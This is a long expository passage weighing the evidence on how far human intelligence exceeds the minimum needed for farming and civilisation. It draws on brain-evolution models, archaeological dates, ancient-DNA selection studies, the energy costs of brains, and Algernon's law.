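Muthukrishna and colleagues find that "rich" environments favour large brains, while González-Forero finds that "challenging" ones do. In both cases knowledge or skill has to bring a large reward, even though the two terms sound like opposites. Muthukrishna and colleagues regard the two approaches as potentially complementary. The main difference is that they simulate culture directly, whereas González-Forero only assumes returns to learning that culture might explain.

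The ecological model's match with seven human and pre-human species is limited evidence for it, because González-Forero used the mix of challenges that best fitted each species. Changing one important assumption can make the predicted brains much smaller. Brain size in the model also levels off at about the modern human size, so it doesn't support a long runaway. Ecological selection could still leave a species far above the threshold for farming if the foraging life that produced its brain was more demanding than farming. Neither model includes a threshold for civilisation, so neither can measure how far a species exceeds it.

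### How much a runaway process could add

Even a runaway process raises a species' average intelligence in small steps, so any large overshoot has to build up during the delay before civilisation. If that delay is short enough, the cause of brain growth hardly matters.

On González-Forero's timescale, if a mutation takes 500 generations to spread and a generation is 23 years, each step takes 11,500 years, about as long as farming has existed. The brain's growth of 0.7 kilograms takes several hundred steps, so a typical step adds about two grams. In this model, a species that began farming within one step of crossing the threshold would have had almost no time to evolve beyond it.

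The delay has to be much shorter if selection is strong and acts on many genes at once. In the invented competition example, a 1,000-year delay adds only 0.4 SDs, or 6 IQ points, but a 10,000-year delay adds 50 points. With the strong mate choice described above, even 2,000 years would add 30 points. Brain volume grew far more slowly than this over the long run, so any runaway processes this strong were probably brief or did little to enlarge the brain.

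How long the delay lasted may also depend on why brains grew. If culture drove the growth, the knowledge that made larger brains worthwhile would also have brought people closer to farming, so civilisation might have followed fairly soon if the climate allowed it. Competition for mates doesn't tend to bring a species closer to farming, so it could have made one far cleverer than farming required long before it began to farm.

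## Whether the dates of farming and cities fit the argument

Archaeological evidence helps establish how long people were capable of farming before they started. Most of the dates below for the ice age and the Near East come from *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2001). The Pleistocene was the epoch of repeated ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm epoch that followed. The date for the first farmers comes from *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (Matranga, 2024).

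| Years ago | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 to 7 million | Human and chimpanzee lineages separate |
| 300,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* |
| 130,000 | Previous warm period begins |
| 115,000 | Last glacial period begins |
| 14,500 | Foragers settle in Near Eastern villages during a warm spell |
| 12,900 | Severe cold returns |
| 11,600 | Holocene begins |
| 11,500 | First farmers, in the Near East |
| 5,000 | First city-states, in what is now southern Iraq |

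*Homo sapiens* foraged for nearly 300,000 years and then began to farm almost as soon as the Holocene started. City-states followed within the next 6,500 years.

### Many inventions in a short time

In 2025, a participant in the online debate over Bostrom's phrase objected that these dates point to climate rather than better brains. Rising seas cut the Americas off from Asia about 13,000 years ago, before anyone on either side farmed. People then began growing wheat, barley and lentils in the Near East and maize, beans and squash in Mexico.

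Matranga counts at least seven populations that invented farming independently between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago. Richerson and colleagues count about ten, and *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* counts a dozen. Richerson and colleagues infer independence because the earliest crops in each centre were local species and the centres had no farming neighbours. People in northern China were growing millet about 10,000 years ago, and *Early Neolithic genomes suggest a local origin for millet farmers* uses ancient DNA to argue that the farmers there were local too.

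A new level of ability is a poor explanation for this pattern. Populations with no contact would have had to reach it separately, at almost the same time, after tens of thousands of years apart. A change in the world's climate, however, affected all of them at once.

The American cases are weaker evidence about timing than they seem, because people arrived there late in the ice age and had little chance to farm any earlier. That leaves four of Matranga's seven centres: the Near East, sub-Saharan Africa, and northern and southern China. People had lived in all four regions for at least about 40,000 years. If farming had been equally likely to begin at any time in the past 45,000 years, the chance of all four inventions falling in the last 12,000 would be about 1 in 200, so the coincidence needs explaining even without the Americas.

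If the necessary ability evolved only once, it must be older than the separation of the populations that later farmed. The Conversation's *How the extinction of ice age mammals may have forced us to invent civilisation* argues that all groups of modern humans have similar intelligence, so the capacity probably evolved before they separated, around 300,000 years ago, and changed little afterwards. That date is uncertain because similar selection everywhere could have kept separate populations alike while all of them changed, and occasional intermarriage could have spread useful variants between them. A safer minimum age is about 50,000 years, by which time people were spreading from Africa across the rest of the world. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, place the evolution of the capacity for cumulative culture within the past several hundred thousand years,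 which is compatible with either date.

### Why nobody farmed in the ice age

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible during the last glacial period and, in the long run, compulsory after it. They give three reasons why it was impossible:

- **The climate was unstable.** Sediments off California show that water temperatures swung by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Greenland ice also records abrupt spells of warmth or cold that lasted only a decade or two.
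- **Much of the world was dry.** Less rain fell, so less land was suitable for crops.
- **The air held less carbon dioxide.** The level was about 190 parts per million, against 250 at the start of the Holocene. Plants grew more slowly and lost more water as they grew.

Bad weather still destroys about 10% of a typical country's crops. Richerson and colleagues suggest that the kinds of floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade in the ice age, so a farming village would have had crippling losses in most years. Stored grain can cover a bad season but not a run of bad years. Foragers could switch to whichever plants were doing well, but farmers depend on a few species, and the places where those species grew best kept moving.

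This explanation works only if farming takes a moderate time to develop. If people could develop it in a century, they would have done so during the better spells of the ice age, and if they needed 50,000 years, the Holocene would have been too short. In the Near East, the fastest case, people took about 4,000 years to go from simple foraging to village farming. That is longer than the swings of the glacial climate, but much shorter than the 30,000 years or more for which people with modern behaviour had lived without farming.

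Richerson and colleagues show that populations grow much faster than archaeologists assumed when they used to suggest that numbers rose slowly until hunger forced people to farm. In the standard model of growth towards a limit, a population that starts at 1% of what its land can support, and can grow by 1% a year, reaches 99% in about 920 years. Foragers would therefore have felt population pressure repeatedly during the ice age, long before anyone farmed.

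The Natufians, Near Eastern foragers who settled in villages about 14,500 years ago, are close to a test case. They gathered wild wheat and barley while the climate was warm and fairly stable. When the cold returned, they went back to a more mobile life, and farming began in the region after the cold period ended. Their ability can hardly have risen, fallen and risen again in 3,000 years. *How Did Climate Impact the Origins of Farming?* (Archaeological Institute of America, 2021) describes sediments from Lake Suigetsu in Japan that also record alternating stable and unstable periods at the end of the ice age.

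#### Impossible, or just not worth it?

"Impossible" is probably too strong a word for farming during the ice age. Foragers at Ohalo II, on the Sea of Galilee, were already eating many wild plants then, and according to The Conversation, farming was probably possible in some places. Matranga points out that people nearer the equator had lived for tens of thousands of years in climates similar to those of the later farming regions without inventing farming.

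Matranga, an economist, thinks stronger seasons triggered farming. About 12,000 years ago, changes in Earth's orbit gave the Northern Hemisphere a greater contrast between summer and winter sunlight than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. In Matranga's model, a band of foragers can move between a hill and a valley. If the valley has food when the hill does not, moving is the best way to avoid hunger. If both are short of food in the same season, the band does better to stay in one place and store what it gathers in the good months. Once people have settled and store food, planting seeds is a fairly small change.

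The global data fit this reasonably well. In the main analysis, farming began about 1,500 years earlier where the temperature difference between seasons was 8°C larger. Matranga also tested four predictions about the order of events, such as that people settled down before they farmed, against each of the seven inventions of farming. The evidence supported 22 of the 28 predictions. In Mexico, though, people grew some crops before they settled or stored much food.

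People who were capable of farming could have had good reason not to farm. Early farmers were generally shorter than the foragers before them, which suggests that they ate less on average. Foragers in the central Ohio Valley averaged 165 centimetres in height and had an average of 11 Harris lines, which are marks left in bone when a child's growth stops and restarts. The farmers who followed were about three centimetres shorter but had only four lines, so they probably went through fewer famines.

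*Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a collection of research on the subject, doubts that any single cause can explain farming in places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains. The near-minimum claim does not depend on which causes mattered most. If any of these causes delayed farming, people were capable of it before they began, but none of these theories shows when they became capable.

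### The previous warm period

Defenders of the near-minimum claim replied in 2025 that an ice age is short by evolutionary standards. The last glacial period lasted about 100,000 years, while the changes that separate humans from other apes took millions. If human ability had stopped rising long before that period, people should have been able to farm in the warm period that began 130,000 years ago. They didn't farm then, so perhaps they were not yet quite clever enough and crossed the threshold during the glacial period.

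Richerson and colleagues partly agree, although their theory is the main source of the climate objection. Archaeologists have found no tools from that period for intensively gathering and processing plants. Richerson and colleagues think people then were very likely "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing farming.

The evidence for a climatic explanation is mixed. Antarctic ice suggests that each of the last four warm periods before the Holocene was a short, sharp peak, not a long plateau. Other records suggest that the climate was stable from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, nearly as long as the Holocene has lasted. Carbon dioxide was also higher then than in the Holocene, and it stayed high for about 20,000 years. Matranga's theory does not obviously explain why farming didn't begin earlier, because Earth's orbit made northern seasons at least as strong 127,000 years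 ago as when farming began.

A different explanation for the lack of earlier civilisation had already appeared in the 2012 forum post on how minimal human intelligence is. It was that diet limited where people could live and how many of them there were. Brains need a fatty acid called DHA, which early humans got from fish. According to the post, a gene that spread about 80,000 years ago let people make enough DHA from other foods, so they could leave the lakes and rivers of central Africa and eventually reach the Near East, which had an unusual variety of wild grains. If so, earlier people would have had no civilisation even with all of today's genes for intelligence.

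The DHA explanation is doubtful, because *Homo erectus* had spread across Asia more than a million years earlier and *Homo sapiens* had reached the Near East by about 100,000 years ago. The broader point about human range and numbers is stronger. Few humans lived near plants suitable for farming during the previous warm period, and in Henrich's model a small group of learners can fail to build up difficult skills no matter how much time it has.

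Capable people can also live in a good climate for a very long time without farming. The Jomon people of Japan had settled villages and huge quantities of pottery by 11,000 years ago. They ate many acorns and other plants, but the first clear evidence of domesticated crops there is only about 3,000 years old. If a capable population in the previous warm period had an even chance of inventing farming, the fact that nobody did would only double the odds that people then were incapable, which is weak support for the near-minimum claim.

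### Brain volume during the wait

In Gingerich's series of fossil skulls, the second long phase of brain growth continues until about 10,000 years ago, so brain volume seems to have still been rising when people could perhaps have farmed but did not. The reason for this growth remains unclear, because Gingerich found no simple match between the phases of growth and changes in climate, other animals or human behaviour.

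Brains may have shrunk after the ice age. Gingerich's series ends with a slight reduction, and in 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated a reduction to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies needed less brain tissue because they could rely more on knowledge stored in other people and in writing. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such reduction. They objected that the skulls came disproportionately from very recent people, which made them a poor basis for dating a change to a specific period of a few thousand years.

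González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compare the fossils with a brain model that also produces a decrease in brain size. The model's decrease is only about 20 grams, and it starts around 180,000 years ago, far earlier than any decrease in the fossils. Twenty grams is about 1.5% of a modern brain, or 0.15 standard deviations. A change that small would be hard to detect in a few hundred skulls and would not necessarily make anyone less able. The dispute over brain shrinkage therefore has little bearing on how far humans are above the threshold.

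### What ancient DNA shows

DNA from old bones gives a more direct record of recent evolution. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and neighbouring regions over the past 18,000 years, and of 6,438 people from recent times.

The main difficulty is migration. If newcomers carry a variant more often than earlier inhabitants did, it becomes commoner in the region even if it has no effect on anyone's survival. Akbari and colleagues therefore measured how closely the people in their sample were related to one another, and asked whether knowing when a person lived still helped to predict whether they carried a variant. In simplified form, their model is:

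ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + st + g

Here p is the frequency of the variant, t is time, a is a constant, and g is the part that relatedness can account for. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of carrying the variant, which changes at a steady rate, s, when selection is steady. If s is clearly above or below zero, the variant has moved in one direction more consistently than migration and drift would explain.

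The researchers found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted, many of them involved in immunity. But they estimate that selection in a constant direction explains only about 2% of the variation in variant frequencies over time.

#### Scores for whole traits

To study traits shaped by many genes, Akbari and colleagues calculated polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up many variants, each weighted by its statistical association with a trait in people living today. They then estimated how far the average score had moved in 10,000 years, after allowing for relatedness:

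| Trait that the score predicts today | Change in 10,000 years, in SDs of the score |
| --- | --- |
| Light skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Intelligence-test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |

The margin of error on each figure is between 0.10 and 0.13. The scores for test results, income and schooling rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend has been close to zero since.

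No single variant had much influence. The researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome from the analysis, depending on the trait, before these three signals disappeared. If the rise of 0.74 SDs were a rise in ability itself, and heritability were 0.5, the breeder's equation would imply that each extra SD of ability brought only about 0.4% more surviving children, a difference too small to notice in a single generation.

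#### Whether the signal is real

Migration can produce convincing false signals. When Akbari and colleagues ignored relatedness, the score for height seemed to change enormously, but the change disappeared once they allowed for it. For schooling, they also recalculated the score with associations measured in East Asia, where any leftover traces of European migration should have no effect, and the rise remained. The score also rose when they used associations measured within families, which differences between populations do not distort, but the samples were small and the result was only modestly significant.

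Kuijpers, Domínguez-Andrés and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans*, reported a similar rise in data from 827 ancient Europeans, whose scores for intelligence were flat or fell slightly before farming and rose afterwards. However, they related the scores to dates without the detailed correction for relatedness, so migration could account for part of the pattern. Akbari and colleagues found little change in the last 2,000 years, while Kuijpers and colleagues found a large difference between ancient and living people. Kuijpers and colleagues warn that the poorer quality of ancient DNA could explain some of that difference.

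#### Whether it concerns intelligence

Akbari and colleagues are cautious about what selection favoured, because the effects of these variants come from studies of industrialised societies, and preliterate people did not take intelligence tests or go to school. Variants associated with more schooling today also tend to be associated with a lower risk of traits linked to diabetes, so selection might have acted on how people's bodies used food. The researchers split the schooling score into a part related to test performance and a part related to everything else, such as persistence. Both parts rose, and the difference between them was not significant.

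The income score rose more than the test score, which is a further reason to suspect that selection was not acting on reasoning alone. Predictors of brain volume showed no trend, although they overlap genetically with the schooling score. If the test score reflects ability, ability rose for thousands of years with no detectable change in the genes for brain size, and fossil skulls would not show the rise.

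### How far past the threshold

Akbari and colleagues assume 29-year generations, which means the test score rose by about 0.002 SDs per generation. That is roughly 20 times the long-run rate for brain volume.

An SD of a polygenic score is not an SD of ability, however, because the score captures only some of the genes involved. If, for illustration, the score has a correlation of 0.25 with test results, the variants in it would have raised ability by only 0.74 × 0.25, or about 0.19 SDs. But if selection favoured that ability directly, it would also have acted on the genes that the score misses. With a heritability of 0.5, the total rise would then be 0.74 × 0.5/0.25, or about 1.5 SDs. The estimated rise therefore depends heavily on what selection was favouring.

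Multiplying each rate by the delay gives the overshoot:

| Basis for the rate | SDs per generation | Delay of 10,000 years | Delay of 100,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fossil brain volume | 0.0001 | 0.04 SDs | 0.4 SDs |
| Only the variants in the test score | 0.0005 | 0.19 SDs | 1.9 SDs |
| One SD of score counted as one SD of ability | 0.002 | 0.74 SDs | 7.4 SDs |
| Direct selection on all the genes involved | 0.004 | 1.5 SDs | 15 SDs |

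The last two figures in the right-hand column, 7.4 and 15 SDs, are not credible. They would put people 100,000 years ago more than 100 IQ points below people today, although those people made complex tools and had brains about as large as ours. Akbari and colleagues give a more general reason not to project their results backwards. If selection this widespread had continued at constant strength for tens of thousands of years, many variants would have become universal in some populations and absent from others, but geneticists find very few such variants. Selection must have changed direction often, been weaker before the Holocene, or both.

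The DNA also mostly records what happened after farming began, whereas the founders' overshoot built up beforehand. The flat scores that Kuijpers and colleagues found before farming would imply that the wait added almost nothing, but they come from a small number of very old genomes. Ancient DNA also doesn't reach back to the main growth of the human brain. Whalen, writing in The Debrief, quotes the geneticist David Reich, a co-author of the 2026 paper, as saying that ancient DNA can't cover what he calls the most important period in human evolution, 1 to 2 million years ago.

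The delay was plausibly about 38,000 years, if people became capable of farming around 50,000 years ago. The fossil rate then gives an overshoot of 2 or 3 IQ points, and the rate based only on the variants in the test score gives about 10. If people were capable 300,000 years ago, even the fossil rate gives nearly 20. The most reasonable guess therefore seems to be an overshoot between a few points and about 20. The first farmers would then have been fairly close to the minimum, though not necessarily "only just" able to farm. The overshoot could still be much larger if ability rose quickly while brain volume did not.

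People alive today could be further above the threshold for farming than the first farmers were. Technically Exists assumed that 12,000 years was too short for noticeable change, but a rise of 0.74 SDs would be 11 IQ points. Even the low conversion of 0.19 SDs would be nearly 3 points.

### Selection after farming began

If the relaxed-selection argument is right, ability should have stopped rising once civilisation removed the need for more of it. In West Eurasia, genetic scores for test results and schooling kept rising for thousands of years after people began to farm and after the first cities appeared. If those scores track ability even roughly, neither farming nor city life ended selection for it.

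This is a more serious problem for Miles than for the online conjecture about "minimum viable intelligence". Miles thinks the rise ended long before the Holocene, whereas under the conjecture it ends only when technology is advanced enough. A trend that began to fade about 2,000 years ago is at least compatible with the conjecture. But it began to fade long before modern medicine or industry, so technology is not an obvious cause.

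Miles could answer that the scores reflect health or temperament and not intelligence, and the DNA evidence doesn't rule this out. The DNA also comes from only one part of the world. Selection on these traits can also reverse. Akbari and colleagues cite evidence from Iceland that over the last century people with higher genetic scores for schooling had fewer children, the opposite of the long-term trend. If the cleverer members of a civilised species have fewer children, its intelligence could fall back towards the threshold it once crossed.

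## What holds a species' intelligence down

Cleverer individuals can leave fewer descendants for reasons unrelated to civilisation. Their brains may use too much food, make birth more dangerous or take too long to grow. A species' intelligence is at evolutionary equilibrium when the disadvantages of being slightly cleverer cancel out the advantages.

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky explains this balance by comparing the brain with the immune system. An animal can use the energy in its food for either. If one more unit of energy would add more surviving offspring in the immune system than in the brain, animals whose genes moved energy there would leave more descendants, and brains would shrink. Each further unit would then help the immune system less, and each unit taken from the brain would do more harm. The shift would stop when one more unit would add the same number of surviving offspring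 in either place.

Extra intelligence can still be useful at that point, but it adds no more to the number of descendants an animal leaves than using the same food elsewhere in the body would.

### What growing brains imply

Suppose a mutation lets a human brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If better thinking brought little further advantage, for example because hunters could already outwit their prey, selection would favor the smaller brain, and the saved energy would go to other uses. In the human lineage, brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how brains worked made additional brain tissue more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which people may buy so much more light when lamps become more efficient that they spend more on lighting than before.

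A simple model shows when this happens. Let E be the energy that goes to the brain, a the amount of thinking each unit of energy provides, and c the fitness lost by taking a unit from the rest of the body. Selection favours the E that makes the benefit of thinking, minus cE, as large as possible. The table gives the result for three possible benefits, where k is a constant:

| Benefit of thinking | Best E | If efficiency (a) doubles | If energy costs half as much (c) |
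| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2k√(aE) | k²a/c² | E doubles | E quadruples |
| k ln(aE) | k/c | E stays the same | E doubles |
| −k/(aE) | √(k/(ac)) | E falls by 29% | E rises by 41% |

Returns diminish in all three rows, most slowly in the top one. Greater efficiency can enlarge the brain even when returns diminish, but only if they diminish more slowly than they do for a logarithm.

The last column weakens the inference, because brains also grow when energy becomes easier to spare, even if thinking is no more useful than before. Human ancestors changed their diet while their brains were growing. Still, with the steep returns in the bottom row, energy would have to become 16 times easier to spare for the brain to use four times as much of it, and a better diet alone probably did not achieve that.

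Yudkowsky also separates how much a larger brain improves thinking from how much better thinking increases the number of descendants. The second effect can be small even when the first is large. For example, John von Neumann had one child, though many colleagues considered him the cleverest person they had met. Yudkowsky concludes that very recent evolution has not strongly selected for brain size itself, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people.

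### The energy a brain uses

The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the figure at 20–25%, compared with about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3–4% in most mammals. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* explains that the body cannot reduce the brain's energy supply during starvation, and that interruptions to it tend to do lasting damage.

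In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler pointed out that humans use no more energy at rest than other mammals of their size, and that human guts are unusually small. In their expensive tissue hypothesis, they proposed that a richer diet let the gut shrink, which freed energy for the brain.

Later tests have given this idea limited support. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) cites a comparison of 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. After adjusting for body size excluding fat, the comparison found no tendency for larger-brained species to have smaller guts, hearts, livers or kidneys. It did suggest a trade-off between brain size and body fat.

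In *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024) scanned 70 young women to look for trade-offs within one species. Their estimates suggested that women who had invested more in brain tissue had less muscle and smaller organs, and also less fat, but the margins of error for both estimates included the possibility of no trade-off. They did not measure the gut, because its movements blur the scans. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, since differences in childhood nutrition can produce trade-offs unrelated to evolution.

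#### Hours of eating

The neuroscientists Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel asked in 2012 how many neurons an ape could feed. National Geographic's *Why don’t apes have bigger brains?* describes their calculation, which used data on 17 primate species. Larger primates get more food per hour, but their bodies also need more. For a given number of feeding hours, there is therefore a largest possible number of neurons, and a limit on the weight of an animal that has that many:

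| Hours of feeding per day | Most neurons | Greatest weight with that many neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 23 billion | 8 kg |
| 8 | 53 billion | 24 kg |
| 10 | 113 billion | 64 kg |

Humans have about 86 billion neurons. *Homo erectus* had an estimated 62 billion and would have needed to spend more than eight hours a day eating raw food to support them. Later human species would have needed about nine. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel concluded that cooking made larger brains possible, because cooked food takes less time to eat and provides more energy.

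Karin Isler, who studies the evolution of brain size, objected that the calculation ignores the quality of each species' diet and relies heavily on the gorilla. Gorillas eat many leaves, which take a long time to provide much energy. Cornélio and colleagues rebuilt the model so that the energy gained per hour no longer depended on body size:

hours × kcal per hour = 103 × (weight without brain in kg)^0.75 + 6 × (billions of neurons)

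In this model, a 70 kg human with 86 billion neurons needs about 2,970 kilocalories a day, of which the brain uses about 520. Finding that much food takes about 12 hours at 250 kilocalories an hour, but about six at 500. Doubling the number of neurons would add about an hour at the higher rate. Skill at finding food therefore matters far more in the model than a trade-off between brain and body.

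Cornélio and colleagues also doubt that cooking started the growth in brain size. The oldest strong evidence they list for control of fire is about 790,000 years old, and some human ancestors had brains nearly twice the size of an *Australopithecus* brain long before that. In their experiment, mice got no more energy from cooked beef than from raw. The experiment is weak evidence against cooking in general, because it did not test starchy roots, which are much easier to digest when cooked.

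The energy limit on brains depends on how people live. A population that learned to get twice as much food per hour could support brains that needed more energy than its ancestors could get. Energy also limits the number of neurons more directly than it limits intelligence, since a better arrangement of the same neurons could increase intelligence without necessarily requiring more food.

### Birth and childhood

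A human baby's head is a tight fit for its mother's pelvis. The traditional explanation is that upright walking keeps the pelvis narrow, so more mothers would have died giving birth to babies with larger heads. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) includes this among the limits that modern medicine has loosened, since surgeons can now deliver babies by caesarean section.

Difficult birth does not seem to have set an absolute limit on head size. Yudkowsky notes that some people have larger than average heads and that their mothers survived giving birth to them. Difficult birth could explain why no one has a head three times the normal size, but it explains less well why the average head is not a few per cent larger.

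The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed a metabolic explanation in 2012. By the end of pregnancy, a woman uses energy at roughly twice her normal resting rate, close to the most a body can sustain for months. Birth happens when the growing fetus starts to need more energy than she can supply through the placenta. On this account, wider hips would not have allowed much larger newborn brains. The two explanations are compatible, since a narrow pelvis could make birth dangerous even if the mother's metabolism determines its timing.

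The high energy use of infant brains makes the metabolic explanation plausible. Estimates of the brain's share of a newborn's resting energy use range from 60% to 87%. At age five, the share is still about 44%, according to *The significance of the subplate*. Other people have to provide most of the food that supplies this energy.

*Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) compares 2,580 vertebrate species and supports the idea that parents' resources limit brain size. Among birds, mammals, and sharks and their relatives, species with larger newborns have larger adult brains for their body size. In a separate sample of 1,059 species, those with warmer bodies also had larger brains. Among birds and mammals, the resting rate of energy use had no direct effect once Song and colleagues allowed for temperature and newborn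 size. Brain size therefore seems to depend less on how much energy an adult uses than on how much it can give to each of its young. The analysis leaves out feeding after birth, which is a large part of what human parents provide.

A slowly growing brain also delays reproduction. Suppose 2% of older children in a band of foragers die each year. If a mutation for a better brain adds a year to childhood, 2% fewer of its carriers live to become parents. To make up for this, the survivors' extra ability has to bring them about 2% more children. The same mutation could spread easily in a safer environment, or in a group where relatives helped to feed the children.

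### Harmful mutations

A population's average ability stays below the best that its own gene variants could produce, even if more ability has no drawbacks. Copying errors keep adding variants that make brains work slightly worse, and selection takes time to remove them. Geneticists call the resulting burden mutation load. If each harmful variant lowers its carrier's number of offspring by a fraction s, it lasts for about 1/s generations on average. When selection removes these variants as fast as new ones appear:

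harmful variants per person ≈ new harmful mutations per person / s

In a hypothetical example, one baby in ten has a new mutation that harms the brain, and each such mutation reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 1%. The average person then carries ten of them. If each lowers ability by 0.05 standard deviations, the population's average is half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, below what it would be without them. Milder mutations stay in the population longer, so if each did a tenth as much harm to both ability and fitness, the average person would carry 100 of them and the total loss of ability would be the same.

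The geneticist Gerald Crabtree argues in *Our Fragile Intellect* (2012) that this makes the human mind fragile, because the more genes an ability depends on, the more exposed it is to random damage. Under the formula, doubling the number of genes involved roughly doubles the number of new mutations that do harm. But even with a large load, ability declines only if selection against the harmful variants weakens. In the example, if selection stopped completely, ability would fall by 0.005 SDs per generation, or 7.5 IQ points in 2,500 years.

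The ancient DNA from West Eurasia shows no such fall. Genetic scores for test results rose for thousands of years after farming began. But this evidence is incomplete, because the scores are based mostly on common variants, and many of the most harmful variants are rare.

### Physical limits on neurons

Wiring becomes a problem in species with larger brains because signals have further to travel and the longer axons (the fibres that carry neurons' signals) take up more of the space. According to Scientific American, making an axon twice as wide doubles its energy use but makes signals only about 40% faster. In a brain twice as wide, an axon would need to be four times as wide to carry a signal across in the same time. It would also be twice as long, so it would use about eight times as much energy.

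Brains avoid most of this demand for space and energy by dividing into specialised areas with few long connections between them, but as a result each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances but be less reliable. A neuron signals by opening tiny channels in its surface, but heat also opens them at random. A large axon has so many channels that a few random openings do not matter. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single channel can then set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

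*Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026) describes human neurons as following the same basic rules of signalling and energy use as those of other mammals. It attributes the human brain's abilities to the number of neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

Yet evolution has overcome at least one such limit. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, but in primates they hardly change size. A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, while a human brain fits roughly that number into 1.4 kilograms. An estimate of the limit based only on rodents would therefore have been far too low.

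Some researchers think there is little left to improve. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth notes that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which may mean that evolution has already found the best design. The shared arrangement could equally be a local peak that evolution cannot leave. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit but expects diminishing returns from further investment in the brain.

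### Elephants, whales and Neanderthals

People in online debates have argued that brains are already close to a ceiling, because those of elephants, whales and humans all stopped growing at around 100 to 250 billion neurons. Lack of food can hardly be what limits whale brains. A blue whale's brain is less than a hundredth of one per cent of its weight. Using Cornélio and colleagues' figure for energy per neuron, another 100 billion neurons would need about 600 kilocalories a day, very little for an animal that eats tonnes of krill. If whales could easily feed larger brains and have not evolved them, perhaps larger brains would be no better.

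The usual reply is that neuron count is a poor measure of ability. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but most are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, including trunk movement. Its cortex has only about 5 or 6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in humans. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations* gives the human figure as the highest recorded in any mammal, but published counts for some whales and dolphins differ widely between studies, and a few are higher.

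The size of whale brains also doesn't establish an upper limit, because they could have stopped growing when whales had little use for anything more. A whale has no hands and cannot make fire, so a better brain would give it fewer new ways to get food or protect its young. For an animal that makes tools, the best number of neurons could be much higher.

Neanderthals are a closer comparison. Cornélio and colleagues list their brain volumes as 1,200 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,250 to 1,400 for *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were heavier, which may account for some of the difference. Their skulls suggest that the demands of childbirth and food would still allow a human-like species to have brains at least slightly larger than the modern average. Neanderthals also lived in much smaller populations, so their extinction does not show that such brains were useless.

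### Algernon's law

If evolution has balanced benefits against drawbacks, any easy way to make people much cleverer should already have evolved, unless it reduces the number of descendants. This is Algernon's law, which Yudkowsky named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. Yudkowsky thought human brains were still changing but had already acquired all the major improvements that simple mutations could provide, leaving at best "a slow, upward crawl of the average IQ".

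Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions to the rule. For example, he proposed enlarging one mental ability by diverting neurons from others. A person who gained a great talent for chess but became worse at noticing tigers would have done badly in the Stone Age, but might do very well now.

The programmer Hal Finney (2002) questioned whether evolution has had time to try everything simple. He estimated that the human lineage had gone through about 50,000 generations in the past million years. Bacteria that divide every hour go through that many in about six years.

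Evolution finds improvements more slowly in smaller populations, according to the formulas for the spread of a new variant. Suppose that changing one particular DNA letter would give a 3% advantage, and that copying errors make this change once in 100 million copies. In a population of 500,000, the average wait for a copy that goes on to spread is about 3,300 generations, so evolution would almost certainly find the improvement within 50,000 generations. In a population of 10,000, the average wait is about 167,000 generations, and the chance of finding it within 50,000 is only about 26%.

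Human ancestors may well have been closer to the smaller number for long periods, which supports Finney. But if a change to any of 20 letters would have worked equally well, the average wait falls to about 8,300 generations. Algernon's law is therefore most convincing for improvements that many mutations could produce, such as a slightly larger brain, and less convincing for improvements that need one specific change.

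#### When the rule fails

Bostrom and Sandberg turn the rule into a question about any proposed enhancement: if it would be an improvement, why have people not already evolved that way? They describe three kinds of satisfactory answer.

Both the food supply and the demands on people have changed since the human brain evolved. A brain that used 10% more energy would now be easy to feed, since it would need only about 50 extra kilocalories a day, roughly half a banana. Foragers had to notice predators at the edge of their vision, so being easily distracted was useful, whereas an office worker may benefit more from concentrating for hours.

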